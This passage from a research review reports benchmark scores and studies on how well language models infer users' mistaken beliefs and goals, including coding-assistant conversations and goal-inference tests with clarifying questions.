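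| Model | Belief, when asked separately | Solution, when simply asked to help | Solution, when told to consider the user's belief | The same, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.6 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.9 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 55.9 | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.5 | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.0 | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
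| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 26.2 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

The belief and solution scores use different checklists, so the best evidence of a gap is the difference between the two solution columns without history. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to consider the user's belief raised its solution score by 13 points, although it had no new information about the case. Asking it to reason step by step without mentioning beliefs raised the score by less than 2 points. The model could evidently infer more about the user than it used when simply asked to help.

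Part of the improvement may come from the hint. Every user in BASIS is mistaken, so a model told to think about the user's beliefs has good reason to doubt the request. For the same reason, the benchmark can't be used to measure how often this instruction would make a model reject a sound request. The researchers also didn't report how well the models did with ten turns of history when simply asked to help, which is closer to ordinary use. They tested none of the strongest models available by September 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

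In another test, giving models the true belief and user description generally improved their solutions, while giving them a belief and description from a different case lowered their average scores. A model of the user therefore has to be fairly accurate to be worth using. Reinforcement learning on similar cases can help with this. It raised the average solution score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 31.6 to 41.1 with ten turns of history.

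Errors may arise because the AI often has information the user lacks. *UserHarness* (2026) attributes many failures on theory-of-mind tests to models that have read the whole story and confuse what is true with what a character has seen. Its method makes the model write out what the character observed, then what they believed, and then what they would do.

Ruan and colleagues also looked at real conversations between programmers and coding assistants. Software experts read 100 of them and judged that 47 began with an instruction that was incomplete, wrong or both. In 22 of the 47, the assistant followed the instruction as given. In 16, it asked for clarification but accepted the user's mistaken view of the problem, and in only 9 did it recognise what was wrong and act on it. The sample included only conversations with more than eight turns, which may have run long because the instruction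 was flawed, so 47% could be too high for coding requests in general.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, November 2026) tested language models on a version of Mechergui and Sreedharan's goal alignment problem. Each model received a description of a planning task, the user's mistaken picture of the starting state, the user's plan and some of the user's goals, and had to name all the goals. Depending on the type of task, Qwen3.5-27B got the complete list right in 12% to 52% of cases, and Gemma-4-26B in 4% to 31%. None of the models asked a question first, which is unsurprising because the prompt asked for the goals directly and there was nobody to reply.

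When the researchers told the models to ask questions, another language model that knew the goals answered them. Asking questions raised Gemma's success rate on block-stacking tasks from 13% to 42%, but lowered Qwen's on planetary rover tasks from 52% to 37%. The replies often listed the goals outright, which made the task easier than intended, but some also contained false information. After reading them, Qwen included goals that the user didn't have in 36% of its own answers on average, up from 11%. An AI that acted on those answers would sometimes do things the user didn't want, even after asking questions.
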